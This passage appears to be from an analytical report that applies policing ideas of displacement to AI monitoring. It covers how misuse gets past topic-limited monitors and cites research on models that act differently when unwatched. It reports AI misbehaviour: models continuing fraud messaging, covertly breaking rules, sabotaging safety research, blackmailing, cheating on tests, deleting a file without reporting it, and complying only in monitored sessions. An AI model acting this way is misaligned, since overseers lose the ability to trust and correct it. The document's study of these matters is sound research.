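### Monitors that screen only some subjects

Developers concentrate their strictest monitoring on a few subjects, mainly biology and hacking. This spares most customers from false alarms and gives reviewers fewer conversations to read. The approach achieved its narrow aim in Zhipu's case, where Fable's cyber safeguards spoiled an attempt to extract cyber skills.

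Distillation can get around a limit of this kind without any disguise. In its own research, Anthropic found that a model distilled from a stronger one can give people dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even if the training conversations contained little about either. The distilled model learns general reasoning that it can apply to other subjects. Anthropic gives no figures for this effect, so it is unclear how much dangerous capability a model gains from conversations on harmless topics. But a monitor could screen every question about pathogens and still miss some of the conversations that make a rival model better at biology.

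Some harmful uses can't be recognized by their subject matter. Operators of a fraudulent dating business used Claude to send about 2.4 million messages in two weeks, posing as people who did not exist. Their instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-playing app, and no single conversation revealed that users were paying to talk to a machine they believed was a person. In a few cases Claude's reasoning included a mention of the harm, but it continued anyway. To detect the fraud, a reviewer would have needed to see the whole business, including its payment system and apps.

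Users can also rename a forbidden subject. The propaganda operation in the Central African Republic used Claude to score its staff partly on political loyalty. When Claude pointed out the political weighting, the operator gave the weighting a neutral label and kept using it. A monitor would have counted one fewer political request, even though the scoring had not changed.

Anthropic reports that it found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or its restricted Mythos models, only on the less guarded Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Strong safeguards may well have kept attackers away. The same pattern would appear if attackers had moved to Opus because it was good enough, and the general public could not use the Mythos models in any case. To show that Fable's safeguards suppressed misuse rather than displacing it to the company's other models, Anthropic would have to show that misuse of those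 models did not rise when the safeguards came in.

### Open-weight models as substitutes

Anthropic's report mostly describes resellers and stolen keys, and mentions open-weight models only occasionally. One would expect this whether or not many banned users switch to open-weight models, because Anthropic can see a stolen key in use but not a model running on someone's own machine. Capability tests of these models are better evidence of what a banned user would lose by switching.

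*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares the hacking skills of two open-weight models from 2026 with those of earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from technically minded beginner to expert, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

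AISI also ran a longer test called "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 was almost seven months behind on this test. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and was not among the best at hacking even when it came out. AISI puts the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate of six to seven months is at the upper end of the newer range.

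The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, one full-length attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A user could buy about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude. Extra attempts help when success depends partly on luck, but much less when a model gets stuck at the same point every time.

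AISI's prices are for models running on the developers' own machines, where the developer can keep records and ban users. Someone who wants to avoid all monitoring has to supply the hardware and the skill to run a very large model. The cheapest substitute is therefore not the most private one, and these prices understate the cost of the private option.

Safeguards made switching only slightly harder. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but repeating the request a few times was enough to get an answer. For a misuser, the main disadvantage of switching is therefore having to use a model that is several months behind in capability.

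### What a few months' lag is worth

A loss of several months can matter because much can change in that time, as AISI's tests show. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the simulated network "The Last Ones", succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, "Zero Energy", simulates a larger company, and experts had reviewed its security design. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), nobody had deliberately planted a way in.

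AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the test network in every completed run, without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12.

AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so members of the public should not get the same results. A well-defended company would also be harder to attack than this network, which had no active defenders. A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. If GPT-5.6 Sol had these advantages too, they don't explain the difference between the models.

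GPT-5.6 Sol is newer than GPT-5.5, which AISI tested in April, so it is at most about eight months older than the models that succeeded. The best open-weight models lag by about that much. A misuser limited to a model that far behind could go from always succeeding to never succeeding, at least against a network like this one.

The switching model assumed that every user gets 60% of the watched route's value from the unwatched one. For hacking, the loss depends on the target. Suppose an attacker has a list of 100 companies, 70 with weak security and 30 with security like that of "Zero Energy". If the attacker can break into the 70 with an older open-weight model but needs the newest closed models for the 30, denying access to the newest models protects only the 30. An attacker who is happy with any victim loses little, while one who wants a particular well-defended company may have to wait.

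If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one that can beat "Zero Energy" would appear between about April and July 2027, counting from AISI's test. AISI cautions that the lag it measured doesn't predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the unusually large advances that began in April 2026. Distillation could shorten the lag, and US restrictions on Chinese developers' access to chips could lengthen it. Nobody has published an estimate of how large either effect is.

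AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have an equivalent without safeguards. The value of restricting a model depends partly on what defenders do in those months. If the 30 well-defended companies fix the weaknesses that the new models can find, they may still be safe when an open-weight model catches up; otherwise, the restriction will have delayed the break-ins by about half a year.

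## Controlled tests of AI agents watched in only some settings

Developers monitor AI agents as well as their users, because an agent may cheat, hide a mistake or break a rule without anyone asking it to. When developers find such behavior, they usually train the model against it. But they can reward or penalize only what they see, and agents also work in settings where nobody checks.

Suppose an agent cheats on 20% of its tasks, and the developer checks a quarter of all tasks. In each of the following three cases, training lowers the rate on checked tasks to 2%. If the rate on unchecked tasks also falls, to 5%, the good behavior has carried over, much like a diffusion of benefits, and the overall rate is about 4%. If the unchecked rate stays at 20%, the overall rate is 15.5%. This is the nearest common equivalent of displacement, although the cheating has persisted rather than moved. If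 the unchecked rate rises, say to 30%, this is displacement in the full sense, and the overall rate is 23%, higher than before the training.

### Training against covert actions

In September 2025, Schoen and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason through written rules against covert actions before doing a task. Covert actions include secretly breaking a rule and deliberately doing badly on a test. In 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks, covering more than 180 different settings, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

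The improvement appeared in settings the training had not covered, which looks like strong diffusion, but Schoen and colleagues could not rule out that part of it came from the models recognizing the tests. All the settings were tests, and the models' written reasoning often mentioned this. When the researchers edited that reasoning, adding remarks about being tested made covert actions rarer, and removing such remarks made covert actions more common.

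Better recognition of tests probably doesn't explain the whole drop in covert actions. The rate for o3 fell by 97%, so the trained model would have had to recognize nearly every test that the earlier version had missed. That is possible, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it, but it would be a remarkable change. It is more likely that the training did reduce covert actions, though these tests can't measure by how much in real use.

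In a later paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, some of the same researchers (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) note that the training in the 2025 tests carried over to new settings significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders during training.

### Models that recognize tests

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes two ways the UK's AI Security Institute measures whether models can tell they are being tested. Researchers can check whether a model mentions a test unprompted, or ask it whether a record comes from a test or from real use. The first method misses models that detect a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open-weight models and found that each distinguished tests from real use in some of its internal layers.

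Models don't always behave better when they recognize a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave worse because its actions in a simulation have no real consequences. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which artificially raising or lowering test awareness changed safety-related behavior in different directions depending on the model.

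It is also hard to convince a model that nobody is testing it. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models that were told they were talking to real users still put the probability of a test at 15% to 55%. In an experiment that compares a "watched" setting with an "unwatched" one, both settings may therefore seem watched to the model. This is the contaminated comparison group problem again, and it would usually make the gap between the settings look too small.

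Tests can miss serious problems. In September 2026, after cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed the risk of misbehavior that severe. It has since added tests for the same behavior, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

### Good behavior that depends on the grader

Højmark and colleagues tested whether models behave well because their developers want them to or because the models expect a reward from the grader, the automated process that scores their answers. The two motives produce the same behavior whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. To separate them, the researchers trained two copies of a model on opposite sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set swapped what the grader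 rewarded and what the leadership preferred.

Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. Late in o3's training, the copy that believed the grader rewarded completion broke the promise 87% of the time, and the other copy broke it 9% of the time. Earlier in the same training, the figures were 40% and 24%, so further training had made the model much more sensitive to the grader.

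These versions of o3 had no safety training, and the released model may behave differently. The experiment also changed what the model believed the grader wanted, not whether it believed there was a grader. Still, if a model is honest mainly because it expects a reward for honesty, there is less reason to expect it to be honest when it doesn't believe anyone is scoring it.

In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) tested a model in monitored and unmonitored settings. They first trained Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 to value helping as many people as possible and to treat rules as means to an end, then put it to work under company rules that made it less helpful to some customers. In further training, they rewarded it for good work and for following the rules, but only in monitored sessions. A model that followed the rules only when monitored would have earned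 the same reward as one that always followed them.

| Company rule | Gap in compliance before the rewards | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend the paid plan even when the free one suits the customer | 10 points | 95 points |
| Skip the repair of code errors for customers who don't pay | 1 point | 61 points |
| Withhold answers on sensitive subjects or pass them to a weaker model | 18 points | 43 points |

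The gap is the difference in compliance between monitored and unmonitored sessions, averaged over four training runs. If a company monitored 30% of its sales sessions, and the model followed the rule in 95% of those and none of the others, the company would record 95% compliance when the rate across all sessions was under 30%.

Strictly speaking, rule-breaking did not move to the unmonitored sessions. The model had hardly ever followed the rules there before the rewards, so compliance had almost no room to fall. The rewards improved behavior in monitored sessions, but much of that improvement did not carry over to unmonitored ones.

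The gap depended heavily on the model's earlier preparation. A control model that skipped most of that preparation but received the same rewards developed no gap under two of the rules and only a partial one under the third. The full result appeared again in one Qwen model and partly in another, but not in Nvidia's Nemotron models. In some runs the gap began to shrink with further training, and the researchers stopped too early to see whether it would close. The misbehavior was mild, since breaking a rule meant serving a customer better than the company wanted. The experiment shows that rewarding only monitored behavior can widen the gap, but not how often it does so in commercial models.

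### How narrow training spreads

Other experiments trained models on a single kind of task and looked for changes elsewhere, and most of the early ones studied bad behavior. In 2025, researchers trained a model to write code with security flaws and then asked it questions unrelated to code. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the model gave harmful or hostile answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48. This spread of bad behavior beyond the training task is called emergent misalignment. It largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, so the apparent purpose of the code mattered more than the code itself.

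Anthropic found a similar spread with a more realistic kind of bad behavior. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks and trained it on real tasks where cheating would work. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety research (as summarized in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026).

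Anthropic then gave the model ordinary safety training on chat conversations. Afterward, the model behaved well in chat but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, so a developer who tested it only in chat would have thought the problem was solved. More varied safety training worked better. Telling the model during the coding tasks that cheating was acceptable also worked better. The model still cheated, but the wider misbehavior did not appear.

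Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether good behavior could spread too. They replaced 5% of a model's training with conversations about health and rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. An otherwise identical model received only standard training. The health-trained model did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health and significantly worse on one. Its score for avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, a large improvement, though it still cheated often.

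This is the best evidence that benefits can spread as harms do, and the researchers checked several other explanations using a model they had trained on conversations about many subjects:

- The conversations alone were not enough. When the researchers rewarded general helpfulness in the same conversations, they found no significant improvement on the tests they checked.
- The model refused more requests, 23.9% on the tests compared with 13.2% for the standard model. But where neither model refused, it still did better on 19 of 20 tests.
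- It also did better on 14 of 16 tests built from real users' data, which should be harder to recognize as tests.

The average gain on those 16 tests was 3.6 percentage points, compared with 9.1 across all 53, which implies an average of about 11.5 on the other 37. The more artificial tests may exaggerate the improvement because the model recognizes them as tests, or the real conversations may have left less room for improvement.

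A smaller study, *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026), also found that training on good examples made a model safer in categories the researchers had removed from the training data. But the model had previously been trained only to be helpful, so its safety had a lot of room to improve.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that training on bad examples affected a model's answer less when the question was less similar to those examples inside the model. This roughly parallels policing, where evaluators mostly find diffusion close to the streets that police watch. But a model may represent two tasks very differently even if they look alike to a developer, so it is harder than in policing to predict which settings count as nearby.

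Researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that measured rates shift substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that a single rate can fail to distinguish bad intentions from a general loss of ability. The percentages above are therefore better for comparing models within one experiment than for comparing experiments.

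### Training too close to the test

In one example from Anthropic's work on its own products, training improved a test score more than it improved the model. Claude 4 models sometimes turned to blackmail or sabotage in fictional workplace dilemmas. Nearly all of their safety training had been chat without tools, but in the dilemmas they acted as agents.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on thousands of dilemmas similar to those in their test scenarios. Ordinary examples of good behavior reduced misbehavior in those scenarios from 22% to 15%. Examples that included good ethical reasoning lowered it to about 3%, and a larger set of these lowered it to about 1%. But this training did not reduce misbehavior on separate automated audits. Penalizing only what one monitor detects can remove the visible sign of a behavior without stopping the behavior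 itself.

The researchers got the same improvement by training on conversations in which Claude advised people facing dilemmas of their own. These conversations did not resemble the test, but training on them took about a twenty-eighth of the data and gave better results on a broader audit. A regulator checking whether a developer has fixed a problem should therefore ask for results from tests the developer did not train on.

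### What a tracker of cheating can show

On December 1, 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. It reports how often 20 models cheat while working as agents on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up storage space. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

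OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs, so rates varied widely even among one company's models. If a business replaced Gemini 3.8 Flash with GPT-6.2 Astra in the same month it installed a behavioral monitor, cheating would probably fall sharply even if the monitor had no effect.

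The tracker's average can't show displacement, because it doesn't separate watched from unwatched settings. It also can't show whether a model's cheating is concentrated in a few scenarios. An average of 4% could come from a model that always cheats in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others, or from one that cheats 4% of the time in every scenario. The first model is a serious risk to anyone whose work resembles that one scenario. To detect displacement, Gray Swan would have to run the same model on the same tasks with and without signs of monitoring, both before and after the developer trained it not to cheat.

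Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that cheating on minor tasks warns of problems on more important ones. Anthropic's 2025 study supports this view, as cheating on code came with worse behavior elsewhere. But a low cheating score is weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere than a high score is of bad behavior. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI's models on many tests of good behavior, the average correlation between pairs of tests was only 0.107, where 1 means that two tests rank the models identically.

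Results also depend on the tests. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reported that all five models in the institute's cybersecurity tests tried to cheat. Those models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the lowest rates on Gray Swan's tracker.

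### Trained models and people who choose

Training can change a model's own tendencies, so it may remove the equivalent of a motive, which patrols and identity checks rarely do. Its benefits might therefore spread to unmonitored settings more than those of policing do. Training can also do damage, as when training on flawed code made a model worse at answering unrelated questions.

An agent also doesn't usually choose where it works. It can switch behavior with almost no effort once it notices that it is unmonitored, so the important factor is how well the model can tell monitored settings from unmonitored ones.

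Copies of one model share the same tendencies, whereas human users differ in how much they want something. If training has left a gap in one kind of setting, the gap will exist for every customer who uses the model that way, and the developer can close it for all of them at once.

Unlike a person, an agent without memory of earlier sessions can't learn from experience that nobody is watching. It may still learn this through later training, as Kimi apparently did from the rewards in monitored sessions. Testing before and after each round of training is therefore more useful than testing once at release.

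Researchers can run the same model on the same task thousands of times, with and without a monitor, whereas nobody could repeat the same eight months in Bogotá without the extra patrols. But the model may suspect that it is being tested, which offenders in Bogotá had little reason to do.
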